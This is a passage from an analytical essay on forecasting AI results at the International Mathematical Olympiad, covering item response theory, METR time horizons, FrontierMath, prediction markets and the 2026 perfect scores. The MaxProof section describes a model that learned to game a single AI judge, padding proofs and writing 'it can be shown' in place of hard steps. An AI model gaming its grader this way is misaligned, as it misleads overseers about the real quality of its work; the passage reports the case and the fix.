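where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the chance changes as the gap between them grows. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The curve used earlier to turn MOHS ratings into chances has this form, with an ability of 30 and a slope of 1/5.

One can also run the calculation backwards and estimate ability from results. If all questions have the same slope, the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For the 2025 gold-medal models, with Chen's ratings as the difficulties and the slope of 1/5, the expected number reaches five at an ability of about 39. The standard error is

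5 / √(Σ P(1 − P)) ≈ 12 points,

so the models could plausibly have been anywhere from the high twenties to the low fifties. The sum in that formula is 0.18 for the whole paper. A problem rated exactly 39 would have added 0.25, more than the six actual problems did together, because a result that one can predict in advance says little about ability. The method also has no finite estimate for a system that solves all six problems, since a higher ability always fits a perfect score better.

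Nobody has item-by-item results for most AI tests, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to average scores. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). They fitted it to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language benchmark.

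On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best language models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The statistical model had no built-in trend over time, so the roughly linear improvement comes from the data.

Suppose a model scores 30 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 3. By the formula, a model 0.55 units more capable should score 69 per cent a year later, with a range of 62 to 76 per cent from the trend's confidence interval. If the first model scores 1 per cent, the later one should reach only 5 per cent. But if the best score is zero, a forecaster can't tell from the formula whether the benchmark is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. Forecasters had the same problem with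 P6 in the summer of 2025.

The trend may change. A forecast made with this method in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models were about to arrive. Ho and colleagues detected a break in the trend at April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their break detector gave false positives in 38 per cent of simulations without any acceleration, so choosing between growth rates of 0.55 and 0.69 for the next year is a matter of judgement.

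The 38 benchmarks include MATH, a practice AIME and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, but none of them tests the written proofs that the IMO requires. The scale also gives each model a single capability score, although models have different strengths. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, with separate indices for mathematics and software. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do worse in mathematics than their general scores suggest, while in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and 170 on the mathematics index. A forecast of mathematical results from the general index would therefore have been too high for the Claude models and too low for GPT-6 Astra.

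### From seconds to 100 minutes

Human solving time measures difficulty in a unit people understand. When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal score, he described progress as a series of tests, each taking top human solvers ten times as long as the one before.

| Test | Time per problem for top human solvers |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, primary-school word problems | About 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | About 1 minute |
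| AIME | About 10 minutes |
| IMO | About 100 minutes |

Wei's colleague Noam Brown, in posts that Willison quotes, added that AI labs were still reporting GSM8K scores in 2024. Solving time increases a thousandfold from GSM8K to the IMO, or about ten doublings. If that increase took 18 months, solving time doubled every 1.8 months. But the starting date is doubtful, because developers can keep reporting scores on a test long after their models have mastered it. The series also can't continue within the IMO, because its next step would be 1,000 minutes per problem and students have 270 minutes for three.

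METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has a more careful version. It defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Its model of success can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where h is the horizon and t is the human time. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, a model needs tasks about a fifth as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

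METR had found that models' time horizons on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with revised estimates for recent models and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days.

On 14 July 2025, the day before the IMO began, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and mathematics contests, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On the practice AIME, the doubling time was about three months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about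 every 20 months.

The human times for the AIME are partly guesses. METR took the exam's 180 minutes and assumed that the longest of its 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. It then adjusted for failure, because solving time alone understates the difficulty of a question that few people can solve. The adjusted figure is the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. METR estimated that a strong student has a 98 per cent chance of solving the first question and a 10 per cent chance of solving the last. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the last question counts as a task of about four hours. This adjustment accounts for most of the spread in "solving time".

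The same adjustment would make a large difference at the IMO. Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, but only six of 630 solved P6 in 2025. Dividing 90 minutes by that success rate gives P6 a task length of about 158 hours.

### Could METR's trend have predicted the gold medals?

After the results came out, James Oofou argued in an online discussion that an LLM gold medal had been predictable from METR's work. OpenAI's o3, released about three months earlier, had an 80 per cent horizon of 20 minutes on software tasks. Oofou added six months because labs have their models before the public does, and assumed that the horizon for mathematics doubles every three months. Nine months gives three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160. Since IMO contestants have 90 minutes per problem and gold required 35 points out of 42, or 83 per cent, Oofou concluded that gold had been "not unlikely".

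The conclusion depends on both the extra six months and the fast doubling time.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon after 3 months | 80% horizon after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 4 months | 34 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 7 months | 27 minutes | 49 minutes |

Only two of the six combinations reach 90 minutes, and one of them barely does. Someone who used METR's long-run trend would have predicted that LLMs would miss gold.

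Other participants distrusted the prediction because it appeared after the event, though Oofou replied that an earlier forecast had also been based on METR's research. One participant objected that unreleased models make the dates unreliable. In December 2024, OpenAI had shown a version of o3 that seemed much better at mathematics than the one it released in the spring. If so, a doubling time calculated from release dates doesn't measure how fast the lab's best system was improving, and adding six months for secrecy may count some progress twice.

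The same participant also offered an equally reasonable pessimistic calculation. In May, Deep Think had scored about 50 per cent on the USAMO. To go from 50 to 80 per cent on problems of the same length, a model needs a horizon about four times as long, which takes two doublings, or six months. By that calculation, a model would have reached gold in November, four months later than one actually did.

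Another objection was that a trend in software tasks can't be extended to IMO problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar warning about its own figures, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Oofou had answered part of this objection by citing METR's finding that horizons in mathematics were generally longer and grew faster than those in software. But METR's mathematics tests required final answers rather than the proofs required at the IMO.

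An 80 per cent horizon of 20 minutes corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about 99 minutes, so o3 should have had a slightly better than even chance of solving a 90-minute problem, and should have solved about three of the six problems in July 2025. But in MathArena's results it scored 7 points out of 42, even when it could choose the best of 32 proofs for each problem.

If the share of points is treated as a success rate, o3's 17 per cent implies a 50 per cent horizon of 14 minutes on IMO proofs, and the gold-medal models' 83 per cent implies one of about 580 minutes. That increase is 5.4 doublings, or one every 1.7 months over Oofou's nine months. Oofou's calculation therefore used too long a starting horizon and too slow a growth rate, and the two errors roughly cancelled. It was a better guide than the markets' falling prices, but its success gave little reason to trust the method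 again.

The extrapolation from solving times, if trusted, gave an optimistic forecast for 2026. If the time horizon started at 580 minutes and doubled every three months, a system would have a 98 per cent chance on each 90-minute problem by July 2026, and a 90 per cent chance of solving all six if the results are independent. With a doubling time of seven months, the chance of a perfect score would still be about 66 per cent. The projection from difficulty levels gave four or five problems for a paper with two very hard ones. The two methods disagree because the first uses an average of 90 minutes for every problem, which treats P1 and P6 as equally long. Changing only the time for a problem like P6, to 158 hours, would lower its chance from 98 per cent to about 50 per cent. This mixes two definitions of human time, but it shows how much the forecast depends on which one is used.

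### Solved once in many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 30 attempts can find the necessary ideas, and its successor may only have to find them more reliably. Burnham used this reasoning in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which looks for problems that any model had solved at least once.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

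1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The value of p varies across a benchmark's problems, so the share solved at least once has to be measured. Burnham made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

The gain from each doubling of the attempts fell from 5.4 percentage points at the first doubling to 1.5 at the last. Some earlier research had suggested that the gain stays constant, in which case a model would eventually solve everything. Burnham extrapolated from the shrinking gains and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50 per cent. As a check, he picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

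Adding every other run that Epoch AI had collected, from several developers' models, raised the share to 57 per cent. Different models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model had. Burnham estimated that unlimited further attempts by all these models would raise the share to at most 70 per cent.

The figure of 57 per cent is the more useful one for forecasting, because it is roughly what a later model would score if it reliably solved the problems that earlier models had sometimes solved, and no others.

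FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier gave this idea an early test. Before Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the tier's 48 private problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85 per cent) in a single run, and 4 of the other 35 (11 per cent). An earlier success was a very good sign that the new model would solve a problem, but more than a quarter of its successes were on problems no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes another first solution, which counting earlier successes would not have predicted. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

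The estimated ceiling was also vulnerable to errors in the benchmark, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a grader fault found in January 2026 had denied five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for correct answers to one problem. Burnham had allowed for errors in 10 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent. Some of the problems that had looked out of reach in October 2025 may simply have contained errors.

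Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the three lower tiers of the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 70 per cent ceiling applied only to the models of October 2025 and to the uncorrected problems, so this score doesn't refute it. But anyone who took the ceiling as a limit on the next year's models would have been far too pessimistic.

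### The snail problem after 100 attempts

Burnham reported in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that o4-mini failed the snail problem in all 100 attempts. This is the clearest case at the IMO of extra attempts not helping.

A model can fail a problem 100 times and still have a reasonable chance of solving it with more attempts. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. With 32 attempts, as in MathArena's scaffold, the same model would produce at least one valid proof 62 per cent of the time, though it would still have to recognise that proof as valid. Burnham makes a similar point about FrontierMath. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. Raising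 its reliability on each step from 50 to 90 per cent would raise its success rate from 0.1 to 35 per cent. Making fewer mistakes can therefore be enough for a model to start regularly solving a problem it had never solved before.

The forecast also depends on how attempts are marked. FrontierMath's answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess them. On the snail problem, a test that checked only final answers would have recorded four successes in Deep Think's ten attempts, and a forecaster would have concluded that the model was close to solving the problem. Someone has to read the proofs for IMO problems, so marking hundreds of attempts takes a lot of work.

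The July 2025 contest also shows that a first success can come without warning. The gold-medal models solved P1, which no publicly available model had solved in MathArena's tests, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who counted only problems that public models could sometimes solve would have left out P1.

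## 2026: from a 60 to 70% market price to all six problems

In the spring of 2025, the best public model had earned 30 per cent of the points on the USAMO. A year later, in MathArena's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned about 95 per cent on the 2026 exam, and GPT-5.5 later earned 98 per cent. Forecasters could therefore expect a good public model to solve most of the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. It was less clear whether any system would solve all six problems.

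Over MathArena's usual four attempts per problem, GPT-5.4 lost about eight of the 168 points, little more than one complete failure in 24 solutions. If a system has a 95 per cent chance on each problem and the results are independent, it solves a whole paper with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

A model with an independent 98 per cent chance of solving each problem has an 89 per cent chance of solving all six. At 90 per cent per problem, that chance falls to 53 per cent. A forecast of a perfect score is therefore very sensitive to small differences in reliability.

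Google's best published figure was near the lower end of that range. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think scored up to 90 per cent on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench when given more computing time. The version that won gold in 2025 had scored 66 per cent.

Results in formal proof were also encouraging. The startup Axiom Math tested its system AxiomProver, which writes its proofs in Lean, on the Putnam in December 2025. An official proctor passed on the problems as each part of the exam began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the system solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time.

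### Gold-medal scores from smaller developers

By June 2026 several smaller developers had matched the 2025 gold-medal scores on past olympiad exams. Jiacheng Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *MaxProof* that DeepSeek-Math-V2 was the first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) to do so. Much smaller open models, such as SU-01, had also learned to write olympiad proofs.

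MaxProof is a scaffold for M3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company MiniMax. M3 writes a set of candidate proofs, checks them for errors, and either patches the faulty steps or rewrites the proof from scratch. After several rounds, a knockout tournament selects one of the surviving proofs, which M3 submits. M3 scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USAMO this way. The IMO score equals the best AI scores of July 2025, which eleven months of work elsewhere had matched but not improved on.

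The project also showed how a model can learn to get high marks for flawed proofs. An earlier MiniMax training run had rewarded proofs by a single AI judge's score. The scores kept rising, but the proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to about 10,000, and over 80 per cent followed the same template. The model would write "it can be shown" in place of the hard step. For M3, the team used three judges and took the lowest score as the reward. It accepted that this would reject some correct proofs, because rewarding a wrong proof teaches the model to write more like it. Anyone who relies on AI markers to score an IMO paper has a similar problem, though it does less damage when the model is not training on the marks.

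### A price that hardly moved

Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* was a play-money market on whether an AI system would score 42 in 2026. It used the same settings as the site's market on a 2025 gold medal. In February 2026, the market had 195 traders and the price was 62 per cent. One trader called it odd that the price had stayed between 60 and 70 per cent for a year.

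Some of this stability may have come from a few confident traders. One placed a standing order to spend 6,250 units of play money on "yes" at 71 per cent, which would have kept the price from falling below that level until other traders had filled the order. Another bought a little "no", then wondered aloud whether it was cowardly to give way to people betting so heavily on "yes".

There was also a good reason for the price to stay flat. Much of the uncertainty was about the exam paper, and no news about AI could reduce it. By Chen's ratings, three of the problems set from 2000 to 2025 were as hard as the tiling problem of 2025, so at most three papers in 26 contained one. If a system had no chance on such a paper, a price of 62 per cent would imply about a

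0.62 / (23/26) ≈ 70 per cent

chance on all the others. That is close to the 74 per cent calculated from GPT-5.4's USAMO score, which came out later. The market needed only one system to succeed, and several developers were likely to try, so one could argue for a higher price. Three independent systems with a 53 per cent chance each would produce at least one perfect score 90 per cent of the time. But they would not be independent, since one very hard problem could stop all three.

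Several of the longest comments came from AI trading bots, and some of their facts were wrong. One bot bet on "no" because a perfect score requires solving P3 and P6, which fewer than a tenth of contestants manage. It also cited the fact that AI models had solved only two of the ten research-level problems in First Proof on their own. But it mistook AlphaProof's 28 points for the latest gold-medal score. That was a silver-medal result from 2024, and two systems had since scored 35. Another bot thought 72 per cent was reasonable because DeepMind's 2024 systems had been "near-perfect", although they had solved four of the six problems.

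People on the site argued more about the rules. One trader wanted the market to close within a week or so of the contest, because a developer that waits longer has time to train on the published solutions, get human help or choose from a thousand attempts. The market's creator replied that companies might have innocent reasons to wait, such as slow marking or a request from the IMO to let the students be celebrated first.

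Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* required the same score from an open-weight model. The scaffold could be private, and the model could use Lean and reason in parallel, but it had no internet access and the same time limit as the students. In April 2026 the price was 43 per cent. A bot raised its estimate from 22 to 32 per cent after noticing the same mistake about the 28 points. It now considered DeepSeek-Math-V2's score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, and counted a gap of one unsolved problem at the IMO instead of several. It still bet on "no" because a single error would rule out a perfect score.

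Another comment argued that open models were typically six to twelve months behind the best private ones, which were themselves far from a perfect score. The point about the lag was useful, because if private systems reached 42 only in July, a six-month lag would make an open-weight success unlikely. Traders priced that success at 43 per cent, against roughly 62, so they expected either a shorter lag or a private system already capable of a perfect score months before the contest.

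### The first perfect scores

By 22 July, six days after the second exam, two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores. RedNote, the social media company known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu, had entered a language model called dots-note-3.0, and Huawei had entered a system called Celia. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and set a time limit, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The rules banned human help during the test. RedNote sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking.

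RedNote solved all six problems with dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes the model as a test version and the lightest in its family, which has two larger versions.

Seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42, the maximum, so no student beat the best AI systems, whereas 27 had done so in 2025.

DeepMind had planned to come back in 2026 for a perfect score, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*. But neither Google nor OpenAI, the two companies that had dominated the 2025 contest, appears to have announced a result of its own for the 2026 paper. Tao had pointed out the year before that such silence is hard to interpret. A company might have failed, or it might have thought a perfect score wasn't worth announcing after another company had already announced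 one.

Outsiders could fill some of this gap, because by 2026 the public could use very strong models. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to one system each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. Axiom's result is easier to verify than the other three because a computer can check its prover's Lean proofs.

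### Four perfect papers in a row

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 describes the most informative test of a single model. Anthropic asked the model to write a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem. The model had no tools or scaffold and produced four independent solutions to each problem. One of the 24 attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, so Anthropic reran it with less thinking time.

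Three AI judges marked each solution separately, using a marking scheme that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Claude models and might have missed some of the same errors as Opus 5, so Anthropic also had human experts mark the first solution to each problem. It had decided in advance to use the first solutions, and the experts gave all six full marks.

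The 24 solutions amount to four complete papers. If the model's chance of a perfect paper is r, its chance of four in a row is r⁴. This is 5 per cent when r is 47 per cent, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on r is 47 per cent. The limit applies even if some problems were much harder for the model than others. The results are still compatible with a model that fails to solve at least one problem in about half its runs, although a much more reliable model fits them better.

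Each gold-medal model of 2025 submitted a single solution to each problem, so nobody outside the companies knew how often it would do as well on repeated attempts. Opus 5 used no parallel search and received no advice about olympiad problems, and it scored higher than the 2025 models.

### Gold for 12 cents

Cline, which makes a tool for programming with AI models, ran a broader and rougher test. It gave eight models the six problems, one instruction and a way to submit a final solution, but no internet access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled differences between their marks. The scores below come from Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026).

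| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
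| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

Six of the eight models reached the gold cut-off of 29 points, but three of those six solved only three problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 21 points from P1, P4 and P5, and another nine from incomplete solutions to the other three. GLM 5.2 solved the same three problems but earned no points on the other three, which left it well short of gold.

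Those nine points are the least certain part of the result, because the markers were AI models, which have often marked more generously than humans. If a human coordinator had taken away two of the nine points, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have won silver, but the count of three solved problems would not have changed.

Cline also ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so a model with a total of 30 may not have scored 30 in any single run. The price covers only the best run. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt, or problems at the company hosting an open model, can shift the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, scored 35 here and 42 in Das's test. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is more reliable because several other groups reproduced it.

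Even with repeated attempts, two of the eight models scored below the gold cut-off. Qwen 3.6, the smallest, scored 16, the same as the median student. Public models had improved greatly since the July 2025 contest, when the best averaged 13.3 points, but results still depended heavily on which one a person chose.

A score of 30 wasn't enough for the open-weight market. RedNote had said on 22 July that it would release dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", but gave no date. The model would count only if the rules allowed a score of 42 earned in private, before the model became open. For the market on any AI system, RedNote's result alone met the main condition.

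### A paper with something in the middle

To judge how far systems have advanced, a forecaster also has to consider how hard the 2026 paper was. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), published the day after the contest, gives solutions to all six problems but no MOHS ratings. Contest scores are a rough substitute. For each problem, the table shows the median score reported by Cline, the total for the six members of the US team, who came second, and the average for the eight models in Cline's test.

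| Problem | Subject | Median student, out of 7 | US team, out of 42 | Eight models' average, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Number theory | 7 | 42 | 7.0 |
| P2 | Geometry | 1 | 28 | 3.8 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | 0 | 27 | 3.6 |
| P4 | Combinatorics with geometry | 7 | 42 | 6.4 |
| P5 | Algebra | 2 | 38 | 6.5 |
| P6 | Number theory | 0 | 30 | 3.4 |

Mostly the same problems were hard for students and models. The exception was P5, which seven of the eight models solved, although the median student earned two points on it. The difference was much larger in 2025, when public models failed P1, the easiest problem for students.

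P2, P3 and P6 of 2026 seem to fall in the difficulty gap that Chen, writing as vEnhance, had noticed between the tiling problem (P6) and the rest of the 2025 paper. On the IMO's figures, four of the six US contestants fully solved P6 in 2026 and two solved P3, whereas only six students in the world had solved the tiling problem. At least seven contestants solved P3 and nine solved P6, probably too many for a rating of 50 under Chen's guide. P2 was also hard for a second problem.

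The estimates here assume ratings of 40 for P3 and P6, 30 for P2, 25 for P5, 10 for P4 and 5 for P1, which are guesses. On the curve used earlier, a system with an even chance on problems rated 45 would solve all six about 50 per cent of the time. It would have had only a 26 per cent chance of a perfect score on the 2025 paper, because of the tiling problem. A system with an even chance on problems rated 39, the best estimate for the gold-medal models of 2025, would have had about a 16 per cent chance of a perfect score in 2026.

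If these guesses are roughly right, Opus 5's four perfect papers put its rating at about 45 or higher, so the best systems had improved. The perfect papers set no upper limit on its rating, but a system rated 45 would still fail a problem rated 50 nearly three times in four. A forecast that AI would solve all six problems in 2026 was right partly because none of them was as hard as the tiling problem.

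### Cutting a stick and counting primes

The paper's two hardest problems leave little to calculate, so it was also a better test of whether systems need new ideas or can rely on long calculation.

In P3, as the IMO states it, two players called Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Contestants had to find the greatest length that Liu can guarantee, for every n. It is

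2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1),

which is 2/3 for n = 1 and 4/7 for n = 2. Liu achieves it by marking pieces in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ.

Chen's proof that Liu can't do better starts with Liu's n + 1 pieces, before Xiang cuts anything. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose a group of these pieces, and each group has a total length between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must lie within 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of each other. Xiang lines up those two groups, cuts each to match the other, and halves any pieces that belong to neither. Almost everything then falls into pairs of equal pieces. Each player gets one piece from every pair, so Liu's lead is no greater than the difference in length between the two groups.

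Many people tried a more mechanical strategy in which Xiang, at each step, takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longer one or trims it to match the other. Chen gives a stick on which this fails, with pieces of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. All 32 ways of carrying out the strategy leave Liu too far ahead. A program that tested it on small, tidy examples could easily have found no failures.

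The other half of the solution must show that Xiang cannot counter Liu's ratio, whatever the cuts. Chen draws a network that links the pieces each player takes in turn, and finds a part of it with no loops. Liu's lead is therefore at least the smallest difference between two groups of the original pieces. With powers of 2, that difference is never below the required value.

P6 concerns a sequence in which each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, it begins 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. Contestants had to prove that the gaps between terms always end up repeating in a cycle. In this example, the terms are the numbers from 15 onwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so each term is 30 less than the term eight places later.

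One can find the pattern for any given starting value by calculation, but the proof has to cover every starting value. Chen's main idea is that only finitely many primes matter. In 42, for instance, the factor 7 is irrelevant because the factors 2 and 3 are already enough in 18. For any prime larger than the square of the first term, some earlier term has the same effect without that prime. This argument depends on the order of the whole numbers. Some of the contest's coordinators tried to prove a purely combinatorial version that ignored the order, but that version turned out to be false.

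A solution by brute force is easier to imagine for P5. It asks for all functions f from positive numbers to positive numbers such that, for every x and y,

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x f(y)).

The answer is f(x) = x + c for any positive c. One proof starts by replacing x with f(t) and y with t. Both outer expressions then equal f(t), which forces f(f(t)) + t = 2f(t), so t, f(t) and f(f(t)) are equally spaced. The proof then compares sequences built this way. In a second solution, Chen calculates upper and lower bounds for f(y) directly and uses calculus to show that the slope of f is 1 everywhere. Models may have found P5 so much easier than students did because this kind of calculation is so accessible.

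A system probably could not solve P3 by exhausting cases, as AlphaProof had done with P6 in 2024, because Liu and Xiang can place their marks anywhere and n can be any number. A complete solution needs a way to compare groups of pieces, or an equally general idea. The idea need not be new to mathematics. Choosing two groups with nearly equal totals is a standard application of the pigeonhole principle, which students learn early, but a solver has to see that the game reduces to such a choice.

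In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think showed limited creativity. AI systems have since gone far beyond school contests. In May 2026, a model disproved a conjecture of Erdős. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems, and in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added a broad range of further results.

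### Forecasting a contest that systems can finish

Once a system has solved all six problems, the highest count can't rise, but forecasters can still ask how much a perfect paper costs, how often a given model produces one, and how small a model can do so. These questions need more careful rules than "Will an AI solve all six?" because their answers can depend on the number of attempts allowed.

The fall in price, for example, would have been hard to predict from a trend in scores alone. In 2025 MathArena spent about $50 on each run of GPT-5 over the paper, with 32 proofs per problem, and the model averaged 16 points. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect run cost $3.23. The cost fell to about a fifteenth while the score more than doubled, although the methods differ too much to give an exact rate of decline.

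A low price per run can also be misleading. If a run costs c and produces a perfect paper with probability r, a user needs 1/r runs on average, so each success costs c/r. A 12-cent run that succeeded one time in twenty would cost $2.40 per success, which is not much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's price. The user would also have to find the perfect paper among the twenty. If checking each one took an expert an hour, the computing cost would hardly matter. A forecast about cost should therefore specify the score, the number of attempts, and who pays for the checking.

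Measuring reliability takes more attempts than most people have made so far. After four perfect papers, the lower bound on the chance of another is 47 per cent. To raise that bound to 90 per cent, a model would need about 29 perfect papers in a row, which means 174 proofs to mark. Lean can mark formal proofs. For systems that don't write them, forecasters will probably have to accept AI judges, with people checking a sample chosen in advance, as Anthropic did.

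Cline has forecast that language models running on people's phones will solve the 2027 problems. This is a bold forecast given the 2026 results. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each word or part of a word it writes, solved three problems. Qwen 3.6, with about an eighth as many parameters in total, solved one. A phone model would have to improve on both within a year. But DeepSeek's best model averaged only 2.9 points on the 2025 paper, and a year later the company's cheapest model in Cline's test got 30. People have underestimated models on this contest several times, and giving the phone forecast a 5 per cent chance would repeat that mistake. Still, the case for thinking it likely relies on a single year's improvement, measured on two different papers with different markers.

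## How accurate the forecasts were, taken together

Most forecasts since 2021 about AI at the IMO now have an outcome. The table below gives Brier scores and logarithmic scores (in bits) for the main ones, treating market prices as probabilities. Lower is better for both scores. Where the outcome is unclear, the table shows the score if the outcome is "yes", then the score if it is "no".

The prices for a 2025 gold medal come from Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, a much smaller market with four traders, was about whether an AI would match the best student. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions the blog's author made that January, including one about the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO.

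| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Early 2022 | Gold in at least one contest, 2022–2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | Same | 16% | Yes | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Play-money traders | Early 2022 | Same | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | Hardest problem solved, 2022–2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 | 0.06 |
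| Superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | Gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 | 5.44 |
| Domain experts | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 | 3.54 |
| Kalshi | April 2025 | Gold in 2025, confirmed by named sources | 30% | Unclear | 0.49 / 0.09 | 1.74 / 0.51 |
| Manifold | After 2 April 2025 | Gold in 2025 | 69% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Manifold | April–June 2025 | Same | 52% | Yes | 0.23 | 0.94 |
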